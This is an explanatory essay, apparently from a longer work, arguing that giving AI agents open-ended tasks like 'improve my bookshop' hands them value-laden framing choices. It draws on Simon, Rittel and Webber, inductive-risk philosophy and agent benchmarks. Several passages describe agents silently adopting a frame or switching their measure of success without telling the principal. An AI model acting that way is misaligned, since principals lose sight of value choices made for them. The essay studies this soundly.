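# Delegating open-ended tasks to AI agents as delegating problem framing

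## Open-ended tasks, problem frames and intent alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, with little or no supervision. One example is a system that reads a shop's sales records each week, compares suppliers' prices and places the orders. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, here the shop's owner. Economists and lawyers also use "principal" for anyone who has somebody else act for them.

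Many of the tasks that principals give to agents have a clear goal, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. But people also delegate tasks such as "improve my business" or "do some research on this", where much of the work is deciding what the problem is. This includes deciding which results would count as success, whose interests matter, and when the job is over. These decisions can depend on values as well as facts. This is a problem for the common hope in AI safety that an AI which tries to do what its principal wants will leave choices about values to the principal.

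### What an open-ended instruction leaves undecided

Suppose the owner of a bookshop tells an agent to convert some files to PDF. There is little doubt about what the finished work should look like. She can check it by opening the files, and the job ends when the last one is converted. Her instruction still leaves a few gaps. If one file is a draft lease with her private comments in the margin, the agent has to decide whether to keep them, and a wrong guess could embarrass her in front of the landlord. But the agent can fill most such gaps by following custom and the rest by asking a one-line question.

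Now suppose she writes "improve my bookshop". This task is open-ended, meaning that its instruction leaves the goal, the measure of success or the limits partly undecided. She has not said whether a better shop would earn more, stock better books or give her Sundays off. She also has not said whether she wants the improvement by Christmas or over ten years, whether the agent may cut a shop assistant's hours, or how much improvement is enough.

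A frame is a set of decisions on such matters. It fixes the problem's boundary, measure of success and time horizon, whose interests count, what constrains the work and when the work stops. "Raise this year's profit without dismissing anyone, and stop once the shop can cover the new rent" is a frame for the bookshop. Framing means choosing a frame, knowingly or not. An agent that opens the sales spreadsheet and starts listing slow-selling titles has framed the task as one about stock and margins, even if it never considered an alternative in its reasoning.

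Some of these decisions are value choices, meaning that people who agree on all the facts could still rank the options differently because they care about different things. The owner, her staff and her regulars might all accept that replacing the poetry shelves with greetings cards would bring in another £4,000 a year, and still disagree about whether that makes the shop better.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind classify delegated tasks by several related properties. One is verifiability, meaning how difficult and resource-intensive it is to check the outcome, and open-ended research is among the hardest tasks to check. Another is subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference, as in "design a compelling logo". A third is granularity, since whoever receives a coarse-grained request may have to break it into parts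 unaided. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev et al. recommend that a person specify the values through repeated rounds of feedback. That suits a logo, because a client can look at several and pick the one they prefer. It is harder to do for the bookshop, because the results of a plan may take a year to show and the owner will never see the shops that the other frames would have produced.

### How much people now delegate

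METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements. The newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week when the answer can be checked (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and that length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

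*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on paid work instead. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, have a median price of $200 and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each agent's result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By the middle of 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the company's newest public model.

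These numbers mostly measure work within a frame that someone else supplied. Mazeika and colleagues took each brief, with its input files, from the professional who had done the job, which ensured that it held enough information to finish the work. They excluded projects that require interacting with other people, and work such as search-engine optimisation, where the client has to wait to see whether it succeeded. One brief asks for an animated advertisement of about sixty seconds for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client provides, explaining the company's process and building trust in the brand. Someone had already decided that the company needed trust, that an advertisement would help and that a minute was long enough. A brief that said only "Improve my tree-care business" would have left those decisions to the agent. In the mid-2026 tests, even the stopping point was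 set from outside. A second agent played a demanding client, and the first revised its work until the second was satisfied or the budget, usually $50, ran out.

A small part of the frame still stayed open. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed scoring sheets were often inadequate, because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They instead asked judges whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and the judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. That suggests a widely shared idea of what a finished advertisement or floor plan should be, though agreement is easy to reach when nearly every submission fails, as happened in 2025. It is much less clear who the reasonable client would be for "improve my bookshop", or whether two such clients would accept the same plan.

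Agents do less well when it is unclear how to measure success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, and that staff found none of the designs useful. This is partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best when a program can check the answer and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. The gap may be closing. Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier, but adds that METR has only a few tasks of this kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's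 own work and found that none met the standard for an employee.

Despite this, agents are still being given open-ended work. TechRadar's coverage of the Fable 5.2 launch, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, includes the phrase "for the most ambitious, open-ended technical work". Supervision is also getting thinner. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is about as far from a typical employer as possible in this respect, but if other firms follow, the frame an agent chooses at the start of a task may go unnoticed in output that nobody reads.

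### Why intent alignment appeals

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment in nearly these words in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. If the bookseller asks for more cookery books and the agent orders them because that is what she wants, it is intent-aligned, even if it picks a poor supplier. An AI is value-aligned if its aims accord with what is good, or with human values, whether or not its principal asks for this. An agent that raised an underpaid assistant's wages because fairness required it, against the owner's wishes, might be value-aligned but would not be intent-aligned. An agent that loyally helps a swindler is intent-aligned but not value-aligned.

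Intent alignment is attractive because it seems to let engineers build a helpful AI without first settling what is good. Philosophers and voters have not settled that question, and few people want a software company to settle it for them. A firm can hire an honest bookkeeper without a theory of justice, because it needs someone who will try to do the job it wants done. If engineers could give an AI the same disposition, people with quite different values could each have a useful agent and would still decide for themselves what to aim for. Mistakes would also be less frightening, since an agent that is trying to do what its owner wants has a reason to change course when she tells it that it has misunderstood. Intent alignment also answers what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work has different motives from the person who ordered it.

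In the interview with Filan, Christiano describes a process by which humanity works out what it wants and how people should live together. He says he is scared of where that process might lead if machines do much of the thinking, and he counts this as a separate risk from alignment. Open-ended tasks make the two risks harder to separate. An agent asked for what looks like ordinary help with a bookshop does a very small part of that process when it decides what "better" means for the shop.

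### The argument in four premises

Framing a problem arguably goes beyond faithful implementation, which means carrying out the principal's wishes without substituting other aims.

1. Nobody can do an open-ended task until someone fixes a frame, and the instruction leaves several frames open.
2. Which of these frames is better depends partly on values, even among people who agree on the facts.
3. The principal's intention often does not pick out one of them.
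4. A choice of frame implements the principal's wishes faithfully only if those wishes pick it out.

Therefore an agent with an open-ended task often makes value choices that are not faithful implementation, however well it means.

Premise 2 is about choices that involve values, and premise 3 is about choices on which the principal has no settled intention. The conclusion needs a good number of choices that fit both descriptions, but these may be rare. Perhaps the bookseller has firm views on dismissing staff and dropping poetry, and lacks a settled intention only on matters like which spreadsheet to use. Both premises would then be true, but the agent would still seldom make a value choice that was not hers. The argument therefore depends partly on what people's intentions are like, which logic alone can't settle.

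Premise 1 is only that someone must fix the frame, and the owner could do this if the agent stops and asks her. The conclusion concerns agents that go ahead without her answer, or that ask her questions but never about the choices that matter.

The conclusion is compatible with the agent being aligned in Christiano's sense, because an agent can try hard to do what the bookseller wants and still reach a point where her wants don't determine what it should do. But it casts doubt on the inference from "it is trying to do what I want" to "the values in its work are mine". The conclusion also doesn't depend on agents having poor judgement. A far better agent than today's would draw up a better plan for whichever frame it chose, but someone would still need to be responsible for the choice of frame.

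Human advisers, such as management consultants, also have to frame vague requests from clients. With AI agents, this may happen on more ordinary occasions. Tomašev and colleagues place the need to trust agents with moral decisions at the far end of a scale, where fully autonomous agents pursue sub-goals without checks or permissions, and they doubt that people will ever choose to allow this. If the four premises hold, people delegate some decisions about values much sooner than that, as when a shopkeeper makes a one-line request.

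Premises 3 and 4 are the most disputed. A critic of premise 3 can point out that people intend more than they have put into words. The bookseller may never have weighed profit against free Sundays, yet she has twice turned down a second branch, and she would reject a plan for seven-day opening as soon as she saw it. If such habits and likely reactions count as part of her intention, her intention determines a frame far more often than her instruction does, and the agent's task is to discover that intention. If only what she has actually considered counts, premise 3 is easy to grant.

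The dispute over premise 4 is about discretion, meaning permission to choose among several options without further instruction. Critics of the premise argue that a wish can cover a range of options, and that any option in the range is faithful to it. Someone who asks an assistant to book any decent restaurant can't call the assistant disloyal for booking an Italian one. A defender of premise 4 answers that allowing a choice is different from having made it. The diner wanted somebody to choose, and had no wish for Italian food in particular. Few people would press this distinction over a restaurant, but it matters when an owner says only "improve my bookshop" and the choice of frame decides whether two shop employees keep their jobs.

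## What framing a problem involves

Premise 1 is that an open-ended instruction leaves someone to decide how to frame the problem. This is easier to test on an example with figures. Suppose the bookshop's owner writes "improve my business", and the agent spends a week studying her accounts and finds three plans that would all work.

| Plan | Profit a year | Jobs | Events a year | Owner's working week |
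|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60,000 | 4 | 10 | 55 hours |
| B | £35,000 | 8 | 60 | 55 hours |
| C | £45,000 | 6 | 20 | 30 hours |

Suppose also that the owner, her staff and the agent all accept these forecasts. If the task is to raise profit, plan A is best. If it is to make the shop a meeting place for the town, plan B is best because it would host 60 events. If it is to give the owner a bearable life, plan C is best because she would work only 30 hours a week. All three are reasonable readings of what she wrote. More research would not show which reading to choose, since everyone already agrees on the forecasts.

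The agent can't avoid choosing a frame, because no plan is at least as good as the others in every column. Plan A has the highest profit, plan B the most jobs and events, and plan C the shortest week. Combining the columns into one score doesn't help, because someone has to set the weights. Compared with plan A, plan C costs the owner £15,000 a year and saves her 25 hours a week, or 1,250 hours over 50 working weeks, which comes to £12 an hour. The owner hasn't said how much she values her free time. Leaving jobs and events aside, an agent that values it at £10 an hour will recommend plan A, and one that values it at £15 will recommend plan C.

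### The parts of a frame

The three readings differ mainly in their measure of success, the standard for calling one result better than another. A frame has five other parts, and each can change the recommendation even if the agent measures success only in money.

The boundary separates what belongs to the problem from what the agent treats as background. If the agent looks only at the shop's accounts, the owner's 55-hour week costs nothing. If the boundary includes her household, those hours may mean paying a childminder, which reduces the extra profit. If it includes the street, £5,000 the shop gains from the café next door may be no improvement.

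The time horizon matters when a plan's drawbacks take years to appear. Suppose plan A's 55-hour week would exhaust the owner so much that she would close the shop after three years, whereas under plan C she could carry on for ten. Plan A would then earn £180,000 in total and plan C £450,000. But an agent that looks only three years ahead will still recommend plan A, because plan C takes four years to earn £180,000.

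An agent also has to decide whose interests count. Plan A employs four people and plan B employs eight. If the agent counts only the owner's money, plan A saves four wages. If it also counts the staff's income, the four lost wages cancel out that saving.

Constraints are limits that a plan must respect however well it scores. "Keep at least six jobs" rules out plan A, so an agent maximizing profit then recommends plan C. Constraints are easy to leave out, because the work can go ahead without them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks with checkable outcomes, blurred or removed the goal, the background information or the constraints, and ran five models on every version. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and got no reply. When the constraints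 were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept within the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The benchmark scored agents against rules that some versions never stated, so part of that drop reflects missing information rather than carelessness. An unclear goal often keeps an agent from finishing, which its principal notices, but an agent that lacks a constraint usually still delivers the work, so the principal may never learn that a limit was missing.

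Finally, a frame needs a rule for when to stop searching. If £40,000 a year is enough, plans A and C both qualify, and an agent that stops at the first qualifying plan will recommend whichever of the two it drafted first.

*Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) sets out another list of this kind, twelve questions that Ulrich developed in the 1980s for researchers and planners. They cover who benefits, what the purpose is, how to measure improvement, who can change that measure, and who speaks for people affected by the work but not involved in it, including future generations. The question of who can change the measure matters for delegated work because an agent could switch from profit to customer numbers halfway through a task without telling anyone. Ulrich asks each question about both how things are and how they ought to be, and he thinks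 no method can justify a claim to know the right answers.

People do leave these things out of their requests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that three junior researchers sent to a research agent over two weeks. It compares the first and last versions of requests that the junior researchers rewrote after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained something new. Of those 176, 45% added to the scope, for example a period or a population, which belongs to the boundary, and 33% added a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison, which belongs to the measure of success. The sample is small and contains only requests that somebody chose to rewrite, so it can't show how common such gaps are overall.

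### How an architect supplies the missing structure

The idea that a problem can arrive with parts missing is much older than AI agents. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked what a problem must have before a computer program can start work on it. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI research, and he had in mind programs like the General Problem Solver, which he had helped to write. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it has these features:

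1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply the test.
2. The solver can describe the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider in between. Simon called such a set of describable states a problem space.
3. The solver can also describe the moves from one state to another.
4. Anything the solver may learn about the problem fits into the same kind of description.
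5. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the description predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. Simon thought the difference was one of degree and that few real problems have all six. Even chess is well structured for only one move at a time, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem.

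Designing a house meets almost none of the criteria on the list. The architect begins with no definite test for a good design. Nobody could list in advance all the shapes and materials that might come up; Simon's examples include geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. Models and drawings predict the finished building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. An architect can avoid these difficulties by using a standard design, but Simon set that case aside.

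Simon described how an architect designs a house. The client supplies a little of the structure, such as the size of the family and a budget, which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. The words "design a house" then bring to mind other things to settle early, such as the style, the number of storeys and the type of frame. Next the architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. On reaching the heating, the architect remembers or looks up the missing numbers. The system must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside, and the walls lose heat at a known rate. Heating is now a well-structured problem with a definite test. The architect solves it and goes on to the next, so the current problem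 is always well structured, although the project as a whole is not.

The order of the steps affects the result. An architect who draws the façade first will design a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, even if neither chose a style. A late change can also break a requirement that an earlier draft satisfied, and the architect may not notice.

Simon's account supports premise 1, because most of the structure in it comes from the architect. The client never mentioned 70 degrees or asked for the façade to come first. Few clients would object to the temperature, but some would care a great deal about the façade. Similarly, the agent that starts with the bookshop's sales spreadsheet is solving a well-structured problem, how fast each title sells, that the owner never set. Simon also remarked that the more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to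 supply the constraints. If the same happens with agents, people may give shorter instructions as agents improve.

The principal can help frame the problem after work has begun. Simon quoted an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord specified the speed, guns and armour he wanted, an official drew up several rough schemes, and the Sea Lords agreed on the general lines before about fourteen departments worked out the details. Somebody had to fix the frame at each stage, as premise 1 requires, but the people who had ordered the ship did so at the most important stage.

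### Why more investigation does not settle the frame

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that planners cannot first find out what is wrong and then decide what to do. If the same is true of an agent, it cannot rely on the facts about the business to supply the frame. Rittel and Webber called the problems of public policy "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves.

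Rittel and Webber argued that nobody can understand a wicked problem without already having some solution in mind. In their example, if poverty means low income, the cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills among workers. A planner who suspects a lack of skills will study the schools, while one who suspects poor health will study the clinics. Each diagnosis already contains a remedy, since deciding that the trouble lies in poor mental health services means deciding to improve them. A planner who wanted to gather every relevant fact before framing the problem would first have to think of every possible solution. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same thing, a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The grain of the table hardly matters in most such pictures, but it matters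 a lot if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A chess player can see when a puzzle is solved, but a planner could always look for a better solution, and stops because time, money or patience has run out. An AI agent may stop because it has reached a computing limit. If an agent asked to improve a business is limited to forty steps, it will hand over whatever it has after forty steps as the finished work.

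The choice of explanation also determines the remedy. Rittel and Webber pointed out that "crime in the streets" can be explained by too few police, too many police, too many guns, inadequate laws or a lack of opportunity, and each explanation leads to a different policy. Evidence helps less in choosing between them than one might expect. If a city hires more police and both arrests and offences rise, with offences rising slightly more slowly than the economy, supporters of the policy can reply that crime would otherwise have risen faster, or that it is too early to tell. Rittel and Webber concluded that logic does not determine which explanation to choose, and that people pick the one that suits their intentions.

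That is too strong a claim for a bookshop. Rittel and Webber were writing about things like freeways, which a city cannot build as an experiment and then remove. A shop owner can close on Sundays for a month and count the takings. Small trials like this can rule out some explanations, but several may be true at once. The shop may have dull stock, a high rent and a tired owner, and proving all three would not settle which to work on.

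Schön (1984), in *The Reflective Practitioner*, called this part of professional work "problem setting". Engineers have techniques for building a road well once somebody has decided which road to build, but that decision involves geography, money and politics. Schön complained that the science of design Simon proposed in *The Sciences of the Artificial* works only on problems that somebody has already made well-formed. This is less fair as a criticism of Simon's 1973 paper, which describes how an architect makes a problem well-formed.

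### Whether framing needs a special faculty

In his paper, however, Simon saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems would require a new kind of mechanism. He thought the architect needs only a problem solver and a memory that brings up facts when they become relevant to the work, both of which were ordinary parts of AI research in 1973. He also rejected the idea that all the real work lies in structuring a problem. He and his colleague Allen Newell argued that if it did, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse its structure for the rest.

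He wrote that the main thing missing from the programs of his day was a very large memory of potentially useful information. Today's language models have one, and they can turn a one-line request into a plan with goals, steps and deadlines.

Some researchers deny that machines frame problems. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of AI system with seven features of human problem solving and concluded that none of the systems frames the problem it is solving. Every system gets its objective from a person, and when a test fails, a coding agent changes its plan but not its understanding of the task. Yet the paper also reports that when a prompt leaves the framing open, coding agents mostly assume one and don't flag it as a choice. The disagreement is largely about what "framing" means. In the paper, it means a judgement, developed with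 experience, about which problems are worth solving, while Premise 1 requires only that something fills the gap left by the prompt. An agent that silently reads "improve my business" as "raise profit" has not framed anything in the paper's sense, but the owner will still get plan A.

So Simon was probably right that a machine can frame a problem by ordinary search, but that doesn't mean the instruction fixes the frame. Suppose an agent recalls that most business plans aim at profit and adopts that aim. Its measure of success then comes from its memory, not from the owner's three words. Given the same instruction and using the same kind of search, a second agent whose training included more writing by community booksellers might recall that bookshops are meeting places and recommend plan B.

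The agent could also search among frames instead of adopting the first one that comes up. But it would need a test for good frames, and the instruction doesn't provide that either. The agent would have to look beyond the instruction for one, perhaps by studying the owner's past decisions or asking her.

### Requests with one obvious reading

Many vague requests have only one plausible frame. The question "How is the stock performance today?" names no company, but most Americans who ask it want to know about the market as a whole. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025), models often correctly took it to mean the S&P 500, the most widely followed index of US shares. The researchers had expected models to fail on almost all requests with missing information, but GPT-4o handled 33% of them correctly.

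Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill such gaps. They listed 60 requirements that a developer might have for a program that gives travel advice, writes product descriptions or explains code, and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. It did so far more often for formatting requirements (70.7%) than for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. Newer models probably do better. But how a model fills a gap can change between versions. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that a reader can skim, even with the same prompt. An interpretation of a request that seems obvious may therefore be specific to one version of a model.

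One way to tell the difference is to give agents the same request several times. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) did this with tasks that had details removed. For example, "list top customers" doesn't specify whether "top" means the most revenue or the most orders. The paper called a gap benign if every attempt succeeded and ended in the same state, and divergent if some attempts succeeded but the end states varied. Of 233 incomplete versions made from one set of workplace tasks, only 15 were benign and 54 were divergent. Agents always failed at 146, and the other 18 had become different tasks. *LHAW* prioritized removing details that seemed important and hard to guess, so benign gaps are probably much more common in everyday requests.

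Agreement between attempts does not by itself show that the agents understood what the person wanted. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" loses its age range, every agent will find all the users, which is not what the person wanted. Ten agents with similar training might likewise all recommend plan A, but this would not show that the owner meant profit.

Premise 1 therefore covers requests that still have several reasonable readings after the agent has considered custom and context. The premise can cover a request in one context but not cover the same words in another. If the owner had typed "improve my business" under a letter from her bank demanding £20,000 by June, the measure of success and the time horizon would be fairly clear. Without the letter, the agent or the owner still has to choose them.

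## When a choice of frame is a value choice

Premise 2 is that people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which frame is better, because the answer depends partly on their values. This looks obvious with the three bookshop plans, because everyone in the example accepts the same forecasts. In real tasks, people disagree about facts and values at once, and an agent's bad decision may just be a mistake. The premise therefore needs a test that separates differences in values from disagreements or mistakes about facts.

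### A test for value choices

A choice is a value choice if people could still rank the options differently after agreeing on all the facts, including what each option would lead to. Suppose a shop assistant opposes replacing the poetry shelves with greetings cards because she expects the cards to sell badly. A month's sales figures could change her mind, but they couldn't if she objected because she thinks a bookshop is worse without poetry.

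It is fairer to read "could" as covering only differences in values that the principal or the people affected might plausibly have. If any possible difference counted, even the colour of a column heading would be a value choice, because someone might object to it, and Premise 2 would be true but trivial.

An agent that recommends plan A because it misread a monthly rent of £3,000 as £300 has made a factual mistake, which people with different values would all want corrected. The choice between two databases for the sales records is technical if both serve every aim equally well, but it stops being merely technical if one passes customers' reading habits to an advertising firm. If the owner has written "keep at least six jobs", she has already made a value choice, since another owner might have decided otherwise, so an agent that rules out plan A to comply isn't deciding how much jobs matter.

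What the owner wants is also a fact, so an agent can be right or wrong about whether she would prefer a 30-hour week. Premise 3 covers whether such a fact always exists. Premise 2 requires only that the frames differ in ways people could reasonably care about.

Most parts of a frame raise a factual question and a value question together.

| Part of the frame | Question of fact | Question of value |
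|---|---|---|
| Boundary | How much trade would the café next door lose? | Does the café's loss count against the plan? |
| Measure of success | How many hours would plan C save the owner? | Is an hour of her time worth more than £12? |
| Time horizon | How long could she keep up a 55-hour week? | How much does income in ten years count against income now? |
| Affected interests | How many people would lose their wages? | How far may the owner gain at their expense? |
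| Constraints | Which plans keep six jobs? | Should the shop keep six jobs even if it earns less? |
| Stopping point | What would another week's search probably find? | How good a result is good enough? |

The two questions about the time horizon are easy to confuse. An agent that recommends plan A because it failed to foresee the owner's exhaustion has made a factual mistake. If it foresaw the exhaustion and still judged the plans on only their first three years, it made a value choice. Deciding when to stop searching involves values less often. Once somebody has decided how to measure success and how heavily to weigh the effort of searching, an agent can mostly calculate when to stop, which is when the expected improvement no longer outweighs the effort.

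### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect the answer to a question that looks purely factual, such as whether a trial worked. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. Anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked the question that way.

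Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk, a term they owe to Carl Hempel. A rule that Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used against Rudner makes the argument exact. It tells a person to choose the act with the best expected result, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true. Acting on it when it is false costs c1, and holding back when it is true costs c2. Both costs are relative to the right choice, which therefore costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c1, and the expected cost of holding back is p × c2. Acting is better when

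(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2.

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives c1 < p × (c1 + c2), so one should act when

p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

If acting wrongly costs £9 and wrongly holding back costs £1, the threshold is 9/10. Swapping the costs lowers it to 1/10. Only the ratio matters, so costs of £9,000 and £1,000 also give 9/10.

Suppose an agent keeps the bookshop open until nine on Thursdays for eight weeks. Takings rise, but a spell of fine weather might explain it, and the agent correctly puts the probability that late opening pays for itself at 0.7. If the shop continues with late opening and it doesn't pay, the staff will give up their evenings for nothing. If the shop drops it and it would have paid, the shop loses income it needs. An owner who cares a lot about her staff's evenings might consider the first mistake nine times as bad as the second. She would then need a probability of 0.9 to continue,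 so the trial hasn't shown enough for her. An owner who is more worried about the shop closing might consider the second mistake nine times as bad as the first, and for her 0.7 is ample. The two owners agree on the probability and on what would happen to the staff and the shop in each case.

An agent that writes "the trial worked" and keeps the late hours has used a threshold below 0.7, whether or not it calculated one. It has acted as if the wasted evenings are less than about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as bad as the lost income.

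Setting a threshold involves a value choice when the costs of the two mistakes differ in kind or fall on different people. If both mistakes would only cost the owner money, say £90 a week against £10, the ratio of those costs is mostly a matter of fact.

An agent might follow custom instead of choosing a threshold itself. In statistics the usual significance level is 5%, which means that when there is no effect, a test will still report one about one time in twenty. But Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. An agent that adopts one is making a decision about the staff's Thursday evenings using a balance between the two kinds of error that other people chose for other purposes.

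Douglas (2000) showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the same problem arises before anyone draws a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and then counted liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides from the female rats three times between 1978 and 1990 and reached different counts. For the 1990 count, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They couldn't agree, so they decided by majority vote. Classing every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and puts public health at risk, while classing them all as cancer may burden industry with needless regulation. Hiding which rats had received dioxin couldn't solve the problem, because the higher doses had left other visible damage in the liver. After the 1990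 count, the state of Maine relaxed its rules on dioxin.

The bookshop's agent makes such decisions when it chooses whether to include the week of a street festival or how to treat a large refund, and its figure of 0.7 already depends on those choices.

Douglas argued that values can properly affect how much evidence to demand, which she called an indirect role, but that wanting a result is not evidence for it. If dropping late opening by mistake could close the shop, the agent has a reason to keep late opening on weaker evidence, but that risk doesn't justify reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7.

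### How a human team replaced a vague aim

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a team turned a vague business aim into something a computer could predict. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had poor credit records. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them.

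The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually defined a good lead as a person for whom the dealer could arrange finance. Dealers had different rules, so the data scientists' task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to arrange it.

However, few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team had too little data for this. It turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and these came as ranges, such as 476 to 525, that varied by supplier. The business analysts then pointed out that, according to earlier market research, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. This simplified the task to predicting who scored above 500. But many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which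 includes scores on both sides of 500, and the models could sort them only slightly better than chance. The team tried free tax data and decided against buying data from a credit agency without knowing whether it would help. The project stopped about two months later.

The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, while sorting by score discards people who score below 500, including some whom a dealer would have accepted. Someone who wants as many people as possible to have a chance of a loan will prefer matching. But matching relies on dealers' past decisions and may repeat their prejudices, while sorting by score might lead dealers to consider people unlike their previous customers. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which concern is more serious.

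The change of target was therefore a value choice, although the team made it for lack of data and never explicitly debated the ethics. An agent may likewise have a sound technical reason for every step and still end up with a frame that favours some people over others. Someone judging the agent would not discover this by searching its reasoning for statements about values.

The case is limited evidence because it is a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because problem formulation was especially visible in it, though they saw similar patterns elsewhere. The project stopped before its model could affect any borrowers. It also involved people using the methods of 2017, so we can't tell from it how often today's agents change their targets. But missing data and the cost of getting more could lead an agent to do so in the same way. For example, an agent that can't find out whether customers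 enjoy the bookshop might instead measure how much they spend there, because that is easy to find out.

### Which questions are worth asking

Choosing what to study seems more obviously a value choice than deciding how much evidence is enough. Rudner didn't base his argument on that choice, because critics could reply that scientists choose their problem before the science begins. That reply doesn't apply to an instruction such as "do some research on bookshops", because choosing the question is part of the delegated work.

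Kitcher (2001), in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, argues that scientists look for significant truths, and that significance depends on people's interests. Nobody needs to know, for example, how many books in a shop have an odd number of pages. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, explains why it is hard to define significance without mentioning interests. Defining a significant truth as one that helps people discover more truths doesn't work, because a truth that only helps them catalogue trivia is still trivial. The further truths would have to be significant too, which makes the definition circular. Counting truths doesn't work either, because almost any inquiry could produce infinitely many.

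Kitcher thought that values can affect what scientists study without deciding what is true. A chemist may study a molecule because a company expects to profit from it, or because an earlier generation wanted to protect workers in hazardous jobs, but the chemist's description of it is right or wrong whatever anyone's politics. Similarly, an agent could write an accurate report on which bookshops earn the most or on which treat their staff best. Checking every sentence for errors would not show which report the agent should have written.

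Once somebody has settled the broad aim, though, many choices of question don't involve values. Magnus gives the example of syphilis. Before the discovery of the bacterium that causes it, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to its cause. The discovery made that question insignificant, but it didn't change anybody's values. People still wanted to cure the disease and now had a better way to go about it. If the bookseller asks why her sales fell in March, an agent can likewise rule out many lines of inquiry on factual grounds. If she asks only for "some research", it has more freedom to bring in its own values.

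### Reporting probabilities and leaving the values to others

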